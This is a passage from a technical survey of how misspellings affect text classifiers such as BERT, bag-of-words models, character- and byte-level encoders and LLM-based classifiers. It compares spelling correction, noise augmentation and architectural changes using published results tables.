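The best variant of the corrector restored 29 points for BERT and fewer than 5 for the whole-word network. This moved BERT from 13 points behind the whole-word network to 12 points ahead. The off-the-shelf checker made the whole-word network worse, probably because it could turn misspellings into various real words, some of them misleading, which the search program could then exploit. Without the checker, those misspellings would all have become the same "unknown" symbol.

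A corrector may also change rare words that are already spelled correctly, such as names. If a name isn't in a bag-of-words model's vocabulary, the model ignores it, so changing it does no harm unless the result is a word in the vocabulary. BERT can get some information from the pieces of the name, and loses it when the corrector changes the name, as happened in the paraphrase test. A cautious corrector that leaves unrecognised words alone therefore suits both kinds of classifier, because it preserves names for BERT and avoids adding false words to the bag-of-words model's input.

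At ordinary error rates, correcting the spelling helps both BERT-style and bag-of-words models only a little, because typos do little to reduce their performance. Correction can help most on very short messages, where one misspelled key word can decide the label. In the hate-speech tests, a corrector that changed "haet" to "hate" rather than "heat" could recover much of the performance the BERT classifiers lost.

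## Training on misspelled text and reading characters instead of words

Developers can make a classifier less sensitive to misspellings instead of running a spelling corrector on the text. They can add misspelled examples to the training data, or build a model that takes characters as input instead of words or word pieces. Neither method rewrites names and technical terms, which is a common fault of correctors. Published results on both methods conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in how the experimenters chose their misspellings.

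### How noise augmentation works

Noise augmentation adds deliberately misspelled copies of examples to the training data. The procedure is the same for every kind of classifier:

1. Choose the kinds of error and how often each should occur.
2. Copy some or all of the training texts and have a program put errors into the copies.
3. Give each copy the label of its original. "A terible film" is still a negative review.
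4. Mix the copies with clean texts, so that the classifier doesn't get worse at correct spelling.
5. Train a classifier on the mixture, or fine-tune an existing one further.
6. Test it on clean text, on errors like those in the copies, and on errors of another kind, preferably ones that people made.

Without the last test, a developer can't tell whether the classifier copes with misspellings in general or only with the output of one program.

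Sperduti and Moreo describe a very simple error generator. It puts an empty slot before every letter of a word and after the last one, then picks some letters and slots at random and changes them. Filling a slot adds a letter ("smpell" for "spell"), emptying a letter's place deletes it ("spel"), and replacing a letter with another gives a substitution. This single operation produces three of the four simple errors that Damerau identified, but not the fourth, swapping two adjacent letters.

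Adding misspelled text makes training take longer, but the finished classifier runs as fast as before and needs no extra program. Sperduti and Moreo list as drawbacks that the developer's choice of errors makes some kinds far more common in training than in real text, that spelling habits change over time, and that no training set can cover every possible combination of letters.

In adversarial training, the program searches for errors that mislead the current classifier, adds them to the training data, retrains the classifier, and repeats the search. Some versions alter the word vectors instead of misspelling the text. They shift the vectors slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss the most, and train the classifier on both the original and the shifted vectors.

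### What a bag-of-words model can learn from misspelled copies

A bag-of-words model adds each misspelling in the training copies to its word list but learns nothing about any others. The benefit depends on how many different misspellings are possible.

Take the four kinds of edit that Pruthi and colleagues allowed in their worst-case test, which can turn "beautiful" into about 240 different strings. Suppose the training copies contain 20 misspellings of the word and the program produces each string equally often. The chance that the next misspelling from the same program matches one of them is

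1 − (239/240)²⁰

or about 8%. If the program only swaps adjacent letters inside the word, there are six possible strings, and the chance is 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or 97%. A developer who trained and tested with swaps would conclude that augmentation works very well for bag-of-words models, and one who used all four kinds of edit would conclude that it hardly works.

Even if a misspelling also appears in the training text, this may not help much, because the model has few examples from which to learn the misspelling's weight and a filter for rare words may remove it. This is less of a problem for character n-grams.

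Human misspellings are more repetitive than random ones, so a bag-of-words model should benefit more from training on recorded mistakes than on words with randomly changed letters. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Coulombe obtained good improvements by adding common spelling mistakes to classifiers' training data.

In the Reuters experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, training on misspelled articles helped the support vector machine a great deal when all the test words contained errors, but hardly at all when 40% of them did.

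### What BERT can learn from them

BERT can also memorise particular misspellings. Because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, it can also learn to give more weight to the surrounding words when a typo splits a word into unusual pieces, or to make better use of the pieces the typo leaves intact.

The best evidence on human misspellings comes from *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, a 2021 paper from Amazon. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour fine-tuned BERT to classify what the user wants (the intent) and, at the same time, label the words that fill in the details. In "Play a song by Bob Dylan", for example, the last two words get the label "artist". The researchers used two standard datasets, one of air-travel queries and one of requests to a voice assistant.

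For the test sets, they misspelled 15% of the words using a public collection of human spelling mistakes. For the training sets, they instead generated misspellings with a program based on error frequencies in real data and the keyboard layout. They also tried continuing BERT's pretraining on text with 5% synthetic misspellings before fine-tuning it on clean examples. Intent scores are accuracy, and word-label scores are F1.

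| Training and test text | Travel, intent | Travel, word labels | Assistant, intent | Assistant, word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean test | 98.8 | 95.6 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Clean training, misspelled test | 97.3 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Misspelled pretraining, misspelled test | 97.4 | 86.8 | 98.4 | 91.9 |
| Misspelled fine-tuning, misspelled test | 97.8 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

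Fine-tuning BERT on misspelled text recovered most of the loss in the word labels, 8.1 of the 9.1 points lost on the travel queries and 4.1 of 5.1 on the assistant requests. It had almost no effect on clean text, where no score fell by more than 0.1 points. A program generated the training errors while people made the test errors, so BERT had learned something more general than a list of misspellings.

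There was little accuracy to recover in intent classification, because one misspelling seldom hides what the user wants. The query "book a flite from San Jose to NYC", for example, still contains "book", "from" and two place names. The gain of 0.5 points on the travel queries amounts to four or five of the 893 test queries. When the task is to label single words, or to judge the sentiment of a very short review, the result depends much more on each word. Augmentation is therefore likely to help most on tasks like these, where typos do the most harm.

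In another experiment, Sengupta and colleagues kept the spelling of the training text intact but sometimes cut a word at an arbitrary point before the tokeniser processed it, so "fly" could arrive as "f" and "ly". This alone raised the word-label score on misspelled travel queries from 86.5 to 92.7, which supports the view that unfamiliar splits cause much of the damage and that BERT can get used to them without seeing any wrong letters. But the gain on assistant requests was only one point, and scores on clean text fell by 1.7 and 3.1 points, so training on misspelled copies is the better choice.

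Training on other irregular text also helped. Adding copies with abbreviations, such as "ppl" for "people", raised the word-label score on misspelled travel queries to 90.0, and adding copies in capital letters raised it to 88.4. Capitals probably help because BERT's tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar capitalised word into very small pieces, much as it does a misspelled one.

Augmentation also helps simpler classifiers built on a network's internal vectors. In *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), training on text with ordinary typing errors cut such a classifier's loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points.

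### Why augmentation fails against worst-case errors

Pruthi and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same method. They fine-tuned BERT further on the film-review sentences plus an equal number of copies with one random edit each. For adversarial training, they used copies that the current version of BERT misclassified, repeating this until results stopped improving. They then searched each test sentence for the single most harmful edit. The second column repeats how many edits of each kind are possible in "beautiful".

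| Kind of edit | Possible edits | BERT | With random copies | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 6 | 64.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Deletion | 7 | 59.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Neighbouring key | about 30 | 54.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Insertion | about 200 | 46.2% | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| Any of these | about 240 | 45.8% | 41.0% | 47.0% |

Training on randomly misspelled copies raised accuracy by about four points against swaps, but lowered it by almost five when the search program could use every kind of edit. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.2% with random copies and 89.6% with adversarial training. The retrained models made few errors on their training examples, and Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the models did not generalize to edits of new words.

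That can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's tolerance did carry over to new misspellings in the Amazon experiment. The search itself also makes a large difference. Suppose augmentation halves the chance that a random typo changes the label, from 1% to 0.5%. If a program can try 1,000 independent edits in a sentence, its chance of finding one that changes the label falls only from 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%, to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 99.3%. Real edits aren't independent, so the true numbers are less extreme, but a method can still halve the harm from accidental typos while barely improving the result of a worst-case test.

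The table fits this account, because the benefit of random copies shrinks as the number of possible edits grows and disappears with insertions, where the program has the most edits to choose from. The 41.0% shows that augmentation is a poor defence against someone who can keep trying, but we can infer little from it about whether augmentation is worthwhile for a classifier of customer emails.

### When training and test errors differ

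The other source of conflict is how closely the training errors match the test errors. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith studied this most systematically, using scrambled, swapped and replaced letters, in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017, formally published in 2018).

In morphological tagging, which gives every word a label for its grammatical form, the network trained on clean text correctly labelled about 95% of words in clean text and about 80% in text with errors. Networks trained on the kind of error they were tested on scored above 90% and still did well on clean text. Training on one kind of error did not always help with another. Training on swaps improved accuracy on scrambled words by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on replaced letters, whereas training on replaced letters helped with all three kinds of error. This may be because swapping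 and scrambling keep all of a word's letters, so a network trained only on those errors can learn to rely on every letter being present, which fails when one is replaced.

A network trained on a mixture of clean text and all three kinds of error did well on each of them. The amount of noise mattered less than the kind. On German text, networks trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of letters replaced gave similar results over a range of error rates in the test text. A developer who doesn't know how many typos to expect can therefore choose an approximate rate for training, but should include several kinds of error.

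Researchers disagree about whether simple synthetic errors prepare a model for natural ones. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* reports that in Belinkov and Bisk's translation study, most kinds of training noise made the model more robust to similar noise, but training on recorded human mistakes almost always made the translations worse than the baseline. By contrast, *NAT* (2020), a study of labelling words in a sentence, reports good results on natural errors after training on simplified synthetic ones. The Amazon results agree with *NAT*, and both concern labels instead of translations. A translation model needs to recover the exact word behind a misspelling because it has to produce every word of its output, while a classifier often needs only a rough idea of the word.

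### A gap in the training data or a limit of the model

Brief training on difficult examples, such as misspelled ones, can show whether a model does poorly on them because of a gap in its training data or a limit of the model itself. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced this test and described a third outcome, in which accuracy on ordinary text falls, probably because the difficult examples differ systematically from ordinary ones, for example in their mix of labels.

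Liu and colleagues applied the test to two neural networks from before BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some difficult examples had an irrelevant phrase, "and true is true", at the end of a sentence. After training on only 100 of these, one network, ESIM, recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost. Neither network recovered much after training on misspelled examples, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same. Liu and colleagues therefore count difficulty with misspellings as a weakness of the model. A version of ESIM that they built to receive each word's letters as well as the word did no better.

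That conclusion is probably too strong. A network can quickly learn to ignore the extra phrase because it is the same in every example, whereas misspellings vary. Liu and colleagues drew on at most 1,000 misspelled examples, less than 0.3% of the original training data, and a network that takes whole words as input can learn little from them about misspellings of other words. Their result shows that a little exposure isn't enough, but later experiments with pretrained models suggest that a great deal of exposure helps considerably.

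### Letters alone do not make a model robust

A model that reads letters instead of words can still handle typos badly, even though a misspelling like "beutiful" keeps eight of the nine letters in "beautiful". When Pruthi and colleagues tested a letters-only network on film reviews, one worst-case edit reduced its accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, a larger relative loss than BERT's.

The search explains part of this, as it did for BERT. But the low score on clean text suggests another problem. The network had no pretraining and had to learn English words letter by letter from a few thousand reviews. Correctly spelled reviews don't teach it to treat "beutiful" like "beautiful". Small differences in spelling often matter ("fun" and "gun", "heat" and "hate"), so a network that reads letters can learn which ones to ignore only if its training includes examples of them.

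### CharBERT

CharBERT tests this idea directly, because its developers varied the letters and the training separately. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *CharBERT*, kept BERT's word pieces and added a second channel for characters. The combined model works as follows:

1. The tokeniser splits the text as usual, so "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e".
2. A small recurrent network runs through all the letters of the text in both directions. For each piece, the model joins the network's outputs at the first and last letters into a vector. The network doesn't stop at the boundaries between pieces, so the vector for "ue" also reflects the letters of "nat".
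3. The piece vectors and the character vectors both pass through BERT's layers. After every layer, the model merges the two and adds the result back to each, so that information flows between the channels while they remain separate.
4. To classify a text, the model averages the final vectors of both channels over all the pieces.

The new character channel adds about 5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. Ma and colleagues started from BERT's weights and continued pretraining on Wikipedia, which takes an estimated five days on two graphics processors. During this stage, a program misspells 15% of the words by deleting, adding or swapping letters, and the character channel is trained to predict the original word from a list of 30,000. The piece channel continues BERT's usual training, which is to fill in gaps in the text.

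The CharBERT paper compared its model with ordinary BERT, with AdvBERT (a BERT that had the same extra pretraining on misspelled text but no character channel), and with a BERT that read the output of Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser. The classification task, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and is scored by accuracy. The other tasks, labelling names in news text and finding the answer to a question in a passage, are scored by F1.

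| Model | QNLI, clean | QNLI, misspelled | Names, clean | Names, misspelled | Answers, clean | Answers, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 63.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 76.3 | 50.1 |
| AdvBERT | 90.8 | 75.8 | 90.7 | 71.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| BERT with recogniser | 84.0 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 67.8 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| CharBERT | 91.7 | 80.1 | 91.8 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 56.3 |

CharBERT had the best score in every column. Ma and colleagues call the errors attacks, but a program chose them at random without searching for harmful ones, so the results are relevant to accidental typos. The error rate was very high, at 52% of the words in QNLI. BERT lost 27.3 points there, or about half a point for each 1% of words misspelled, much the same rate as on film reviews. CharBERT lost 11.6 points, or about 0.2 for each 1%. If the losses are proportional to the error rate, BERT would lose about one point and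 CharBERT about 0.4 on a text with 2% of its words misspelled.

The comparison with the recogniser is less fair. Ma and colleagues used the existing version, whose vocabulary probably came from film reviews, on text full of names and technical terms. It lowered BERT's accuracy on clean QNLI text by 6.7 points, compared with 0.5 to 2 points in the original tests on film reviews. Retraining the recogniser on suitable text would have made the test better.

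To find out which part of CharBERT was responsible, they removed the parts one at a time. Together with the results for BERT and AdvBERT, this separates the effect of the letters from that of the misspelled pretraining:

| Character channel | Pretraining on misspelled words | QNLI, misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| no | no (BERT) | 63.4% |
| yes | no | 68.3% |
| no | yes (AdvBERT) | 75.8% |
| yes | yes (CharBERT) | 80.1% |

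The character channel alone added 4.9 points and the misspelled pretraining alone added 12.4, so most of this "character-aware" model's robustness comes from training on misspelled words. The training also resembled the test, since it included three of the four kinds of test error (deletions, additions and swaps). The character channel still helped after misspelled pretraining, adding a further 4.3 points.

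Pretraining on misspelled text helped AdvBERT a lot but hardly helped in the Amazon experiment. The Amazon researchers continued the pretraining for 9,500 steps, compared with 320,000 for CharBERT and AdvBERT, and tested at a much lower error rate. Either difference could explain why their gain was smaller.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much a typo changes the direction of word vectors, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). The average was 0.04 for AdvBERT, 0.06 for BERT and 0.10 for CharBERT, the most robust model. They regard this as a departure from Pruthi and colleagues' finding that low sensitivity makes a classifier more robust, but the two measures have little in common. Pruthi and colleagues count how many distinct inputs an attacker can create, and a vector can move a long way without crossing the boundary between two labels.

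### Replacing word pieces altogether

*CharacterBERT* (2020) describes an encoder that replaces BERT's word pieces with a convolutional network over characters. The network combines runs of one to seven characters in each word into a single vector, which then enters BERT's usual layers. Even a badly misspelled word remains one input, so misspellings don't make the input sequence longer.

In the robustness test, models classified pairs of sentences from clinical notes by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. On clean text, CharacterBERT led a comparable medical BERT by less than one point of F1. When 40% of the words in the test set had a random one-letter error or swap, its lead grew to about five points. Adding errors to the training text as well made both models more robust, and CharacterBERT kept an advantage. As with CharBERT, reading characters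 helped modestly and training on misspelled text helped further.

Pretraining CharacterBERT took 55 hours, compared with 26.5 for BERT on the same 16 processors, and fine-tuning was 19% slower on average. But CharacterBERT classified new texts slightly faster on most tasks because it had fewer inputs to process per text. On clean text, it matched or beat BERT on four of five medical tasks and did worse on the fifth, a small sentence-similarity dataset.

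ByT5 reads text as raw bytes, the units in which computers store it. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so "beautiful" becomes nine inputs. The model's vocabulary contains only the 256 byte values and a few special symbols. *ByT5* (2021) compares it with mT5, a model of the same size that uses word pieces. Both can classify text by generating the name of a label. The table shows their accuracy on a multilingual version of the MNLI sentence pairs, after fine-tuning on English only.

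| Test text | Fine-tuning text | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| 10% of characters deleted | clean | 62.8% | 68.3% |
| 10% of characters deleted | same errors | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| 20% of characters repeated | clean | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| 20% of characters repeated | same errors | 72.6% | 75.6% |

ByT5 scores slightly lower than mT5 on clean text but higher in every test with errors. For deletions, though, training mT5 on the same errors helps more than switching to ByT5. mT5 reaches 70.9% with this training, while ByT5 reaches 68.3% without it. When both are trained on deletions, they score almost the same. The networks tested by Liu and colleagues failed to improve on this kind of task, but mT5 recovered 8.1 of the 18.3 points it had lost. Ordinary typing would cause much smaller losses than any of these.

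ByT5's advantage over mT5 was larger for random capitalization. When a program randomly set each letter to upper or lower case, mT5 lost 19.2 points and ByT5 lost 5.9. Neither model was trained on such text.

### The cost of longer inputs

Splitting text into bytes makes the input several times longer, which slows the model down. On the sentence pairs, the smallest *ByT5* processed 1,339 examples per second, compared with 8,632 for mT5. At the next size up, ByT5 was 7.5 times slower than mT5. Less text also fits in the input. A model that accepted 512 characters, the same number of inputs as BERT, could take in only about 85 words, assuming five letters and a space per word.

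How reading characters instead of words affects accuracy on correctly spelled text depends on model size. On a standard set of English classification tasks, the smallest ByT5 scored 80.5 and the smallest mT5 75.6, but from the third size upwards mT5 led by less than one point. Most of a small mT5's parameters are taken up by its long list of word pieces, whereas ByT5 can use nearly all of its parameters in its layers.

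Later models are designed to keep the letters but shorten the input. CANINE, an encoder that Google researchers released in 2021, reads characters and shortens the sequence to a quarter of its length before the main stack of layers. *MANTa* (2022) describes a model that learns how to group bytes into longer blocks. BLT, a byte-based text generator from 2025 that Sperduti and Moreo include in their survey, also processes bytes in groups.

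*MANTa* deletes, inserts or replaces 5%, 10% or 15% of the bytes in a text and compares its byte-based model with ByT5 and with T5, the English counterpart of mT5. When only the test text contained errors, the models performed similarly. When the fine-tuning text contained them too, the two byte-based models adapted well at every error rate, while T5 got worse quickly. In that experiment, using bytes helped models learn from misspelled examples but not handle errors that were new to them. The *ByT5* results point the other way, because the advantage of bytes on deletions was largest when the training text had no added misspellings. The two studies agree only that byte-based models do at least as well as those with word pieces.

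A less demanding approach keeps the tokeniser and puts spelling information into the vectors of the pieces. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds to each piece's vector a combination of vectors for its first 16 bytes. This improved general language modelling in text generators with 40 million to 800 million parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) builds the vectors from the bytes and their positions, so that similar spellings get similar vectors. In 110 pairs of prompts with and without typos, a small text generator changed its predictions less with these vectors than with ordinary ones, although both versions split the text into the same pieces. The typo test used a single training run and no classification task, so it is still unclear whether the method would help a BERT-style classifier.

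*Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022) argues that CharBERT and CharacterBERT both take a lot of compute to pretrain, and proposes instead giving an existing model new vectors for the words missing from its vocabulary. For a developer who already has a fine-tuned BERT, adding misspelled copies of the training examples is simpler still, because it doesn't change the tokeniser or the network's architecture.

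## Spelling errors in classifiers built on large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a transformer with billions of parameters that generates text by predicting the next subword piece. Its tokeniser breaks up misspelled words much as BERT's does. One system based on GPT-5 still gave student answers almost the same average score when most of their words contained errors. At that error rate, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was close to chance. Other LLMs, including some from 2026, lose about as much accuracy as BERT does at much lower error rates, so a larger model does not necessarily tolerate misspellings better.

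### Two ways to classify with an LLM

The simpler way to classify text with a large language model is to write a prompt with instructions, the possible labels and the text. The model generates an answer, and a program matches it to a label. This needs no training, although developers often add a few labeled examples to the prompt.

A prompt can contain typos in the instructions as well as in the text to be classified. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, found that changing characters or words in the instructions substantially lowers performance. Developers can prevent this by proofreading the instructions, since they write them once and reuse them for every text, but they can't control how the texts are written.

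A classifier can also use an LLM to extract features. The LLM answers several narrow questions about each text, such as whether a student suggests a compromise, and a simple model combines the answers. That model can be a weighted sum, as in a bag-of-words classifier, with the LLM's answers in place of word counts. A misspelling then changes the result only if it changes one of those answers.

### Student answers with up to half the characters changed

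Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system of the second type. It scores a test in which students write how they would respond to a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project. The test measures skills like teamwork and problem-solving, so spelling should not affect the score. GPT-5 models check each answer for relevant behaviour, and a regression converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system with 26,571 answers scored by trained people, and it performed comparably to those human scorers.

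For the spelling test, Walsh and Ivan chose 545 answers, averaging 54 words, from across the whole range of scores. A program then changed each character with a fixed probability. The edits were 40% substitutions, 30% deletions and 30% insertions, and the program picked new letters at random from the whole alphabet, in upper or lower case. Walsh and Ivan call this a worst case because human errors are more predictable. But the program made its edits at random and did not search for ones that changed the score.

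| Characters changed | Five-letter words misspelled (estimate) | Mean score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.11 | – |
| 5% | 23% | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 41% | 3.21 | +0.09 |
| 20% | 67% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 83% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 88% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 92% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the change in the mean score divided by the typical spread of the scores. It stayed small up to an error rate of 30%, which turned "spelling errors" into "speloiVg errgprs" in Walsh and Ivan's example. A sharp fall starting at 40% would be expected if the models use the readable words to work out the others, because that fails when too few readable words are left.

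Walsh and Ivan established a floor for these scores in a second experiment by pairing the unaltered answers with questions about a different skill, which gave a mean of 1.69. At a 50% error rate, the answers scored no better than these mismatched ones. Relative to that floor, the system had lost 9% of its usable range at a 30% error rate and 61% at 40%.

A stable mean is weaker evidence than stable scores for individual answers. If errors raised half the scores by one point and lowered the other half by one point, the mean would stay the same, but many students near a pass mark would get a different result. The effect sizes can't rule this out, since they match values calculated from the means and spreads alone. The spread at 30% was almost the same as on clean text (1.18 against 1.17), so the system still gave high and low scores, though not necessarily to the same students. Walsh and Ivan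 don't report how many scores changed or by how much.

The researchers also didn't test any other classifier on the same answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the tolerance comes from GPT-5. Some of it may come from the answers, which were several sentences long, because a student who suggests a compromise usually does so in more than one word. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

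### Keyboard errors and smaller open models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions. Their error generator, MULTYPO, bases typos on each language's keyboard layout. It changes longer words more often, never alters numbers or the first letter of a word, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with MULTYPO's typos to be natural, compared with fewer than 5 for a generator that ignored the keyboard layout.

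The classification task was XNLI, a multilingual version of the sentence pairs in MNLI. Each prompt included three solved examples. The Qwen models' average score hardly changed when 10% of the words had typos, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Losses were larger on tasks that required reasoning or text generation. On maths problems, for example, Qwen's score fell from about 40 to about 27 at 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that classification is comparatively robust to typos.

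That conclusion looks weaker after allowing for guessing. The following scores are for one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Task | Score from guessing | 10% of words | 70% of words | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (XNLI) | 33 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 56% |
| Reading questions | 25 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 29% |
| Maths problems | about 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% |

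The model's score fell by 13 to 15 points on each of the three tasks. But it started only 22 points above chance on the sentence pairs, so it lost a larger share of its ability there than on the maths problems. Classification seems robust partly because a model choosing among three labels can get some right by guessing, which limits how far its score can drop.

Larger models usually lost less, though not in every family. The table shows the relative loss at a 10% typo rate for the instruction-tuned models, averaged over all the tasks:

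| Family | Small (1–1.7 billion) | Medium (4–7 billion) | Large (8–13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The language mattered at least as much. Across all tasks, Gemma scored 2.0% higher in English with typos than without, but lost 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. OLMo lost 3.0% in English and 15.8% in Russian. Qwen doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' description of English as consistently among the most robust languages. It lost 5.6% in English but only 3.3% in French and 4.7% in Russian, and its largest loss was 17.5% in Bengali. Neither instruction tuning nor more examples in the prompt made the models more robust.

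Short requests to a voice assistant give a model less context to work with. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) prompted 41 open models to sort such requests, which averaged seven words, into 60 purposes. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered scores by between 1.3 and about 26 points. Models of nearly the same size were at both ends of this range. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 25.9.

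Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by 11.7 points to 60.1%. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell only from 62.4% to 61.1%. A developer who tested the two on clean text alone would have seen a nine-point lead for the older model and missed that it disappears with typos. The test used 500 requests and a single random set of typos, so a one-point difference is only five requests, but chance can't easily explain losses ranging from 1.3 to 26 points. The small fine-tuned encoder that Brom tested lost 2.4 points with typos in 10% of the words, though it had only five options to choose from.

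### Tests on newer models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. One of their four tasks, BoolQ, is close to classification because the model answers yes or no to a question about a passage. A program put one typo in each of 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters.

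| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 89% | 89% |

Neighbouring-key errors lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 7.5 points, or about 0.75 points for each 1% of words misspelled. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, BERT lost about 0.7 points per 1% on sentence pairs, so the newer and much larger model was no more robust by this measure. With errors in 30% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B and the three other models of similar size scored between 52% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

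The results for GPT-5.4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama are less certain because they come from only 100 questions each. It would be odd if GPT-5.4 lost 11 points to errors that did not affect an older and weaker model at all. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. Over all four tasks, it lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors when it reasoned first and 9.3 when it did not. That gap could be chance in a sample of this size, but the results give some reason to doubt that reasoning repairs the damage.

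The GPT-5 scoring system's results hardly changed under far heavier errors than those that caused these losses, but the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers, so every changed answer affected the result. Walsh and Ivan reported a mean, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. The tasks also differed, and a yes-or-no question often depends on one detail in the passage.

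Sperduti and Moreo found that every LLM in the studies they reviewed lost some performance when the input contained misspellings. The newer results generally show the same, though individual models sometimes score slightly higher on misspelled text.

### Misspellings in the training text

LLMs' tolerance of misspellings may come from their training data, which includes vast amounts of unedited web text where "beutiful" appears in the same contexts as "beautiful". BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where misspellings are rarer.

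If this is right, human errors should do less harm than arbitrary ones. On maths problems with errors in 10% of the words, the Gemma model scored 53.8 with MULTYPO's typos, 53.3 with mistakes recorded in Wikipedia's edit history and 46.9 with arbitrary typos that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained similar human errors. At a 70% error rate, though, the Wikipedia mistakes were almost as harmful as the arbitrary ones (16.4 against 12.0), while the score with MULTYPO's typos was 38.8. MULTYPO leaves numbers unchanged, which may explain part of that gap. On XNLI, a Qwen model showed no significant difference between MULTYPO's typos and arbitrary ones at any error rate, so this evidence is a weak basis for conclusions about classification.

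*LANTERN* (2026) also found Microsoft's Phi models more vulnerable to errors than the other models it tested, and attributes this to their reliance on synthetic training data. Text written by another model probably contains few typos. But the Phi models differ from the others in many ways, and their scores on one difficult set of science questions rose slightly when the text contained errors.

The best evidence that exposure to misspellings helps still comes from the CharBERT experiments, in which extra pretraining on misspelled text made the much smaller BERT far more robust. None of these studies ran a comparable test on LLMs, which would require pretraining the same model with and without misspellings.

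### The effect of scale

There is good evidence that larger models handle typos better than smaller ones in the same family, but the evidence is poor when comparing models from different families. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They used only definitions that each model had answered correctly, then inserted a wrong letter or digit into the most important word. Gemma 2 still got 86% right with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. The Gemma and OLMo results of Zhao and colleagues show the same trend.

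The trend disappears across model families. *LANTERN* finds no clear correlation between size and robustness, and the models that lost 1.3 and 25.9 points on voice-assistant requests were about the same size. Larger models may make better use of the misspellings in their training text, which would explain why size matters most among models trained on roughly the same text.

### How the layers rebuild a word

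Tsuji and colleagues also looked for neurons, the individual units inside each layer, that deal with typos. A misspelling can change both a word's letters and the number of pieces it is split into. To separate the two effects, they also gave the model correct words split into pieces. For example, if the typo "youneg" became "you" and "neg", they split "young" into "y" and "oung". They then ranked neurons by how much more active they were for the typo than for the correct word, whole or split, and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

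Gemma 2 had many of these neurons in its early layers, where earlier research suggests that a model combines pieces into words. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which combine information from the wider text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that a model repairs typos both from the neighbouring pieces and from the context.

To test whether the neurons matter, they switched them off:

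| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
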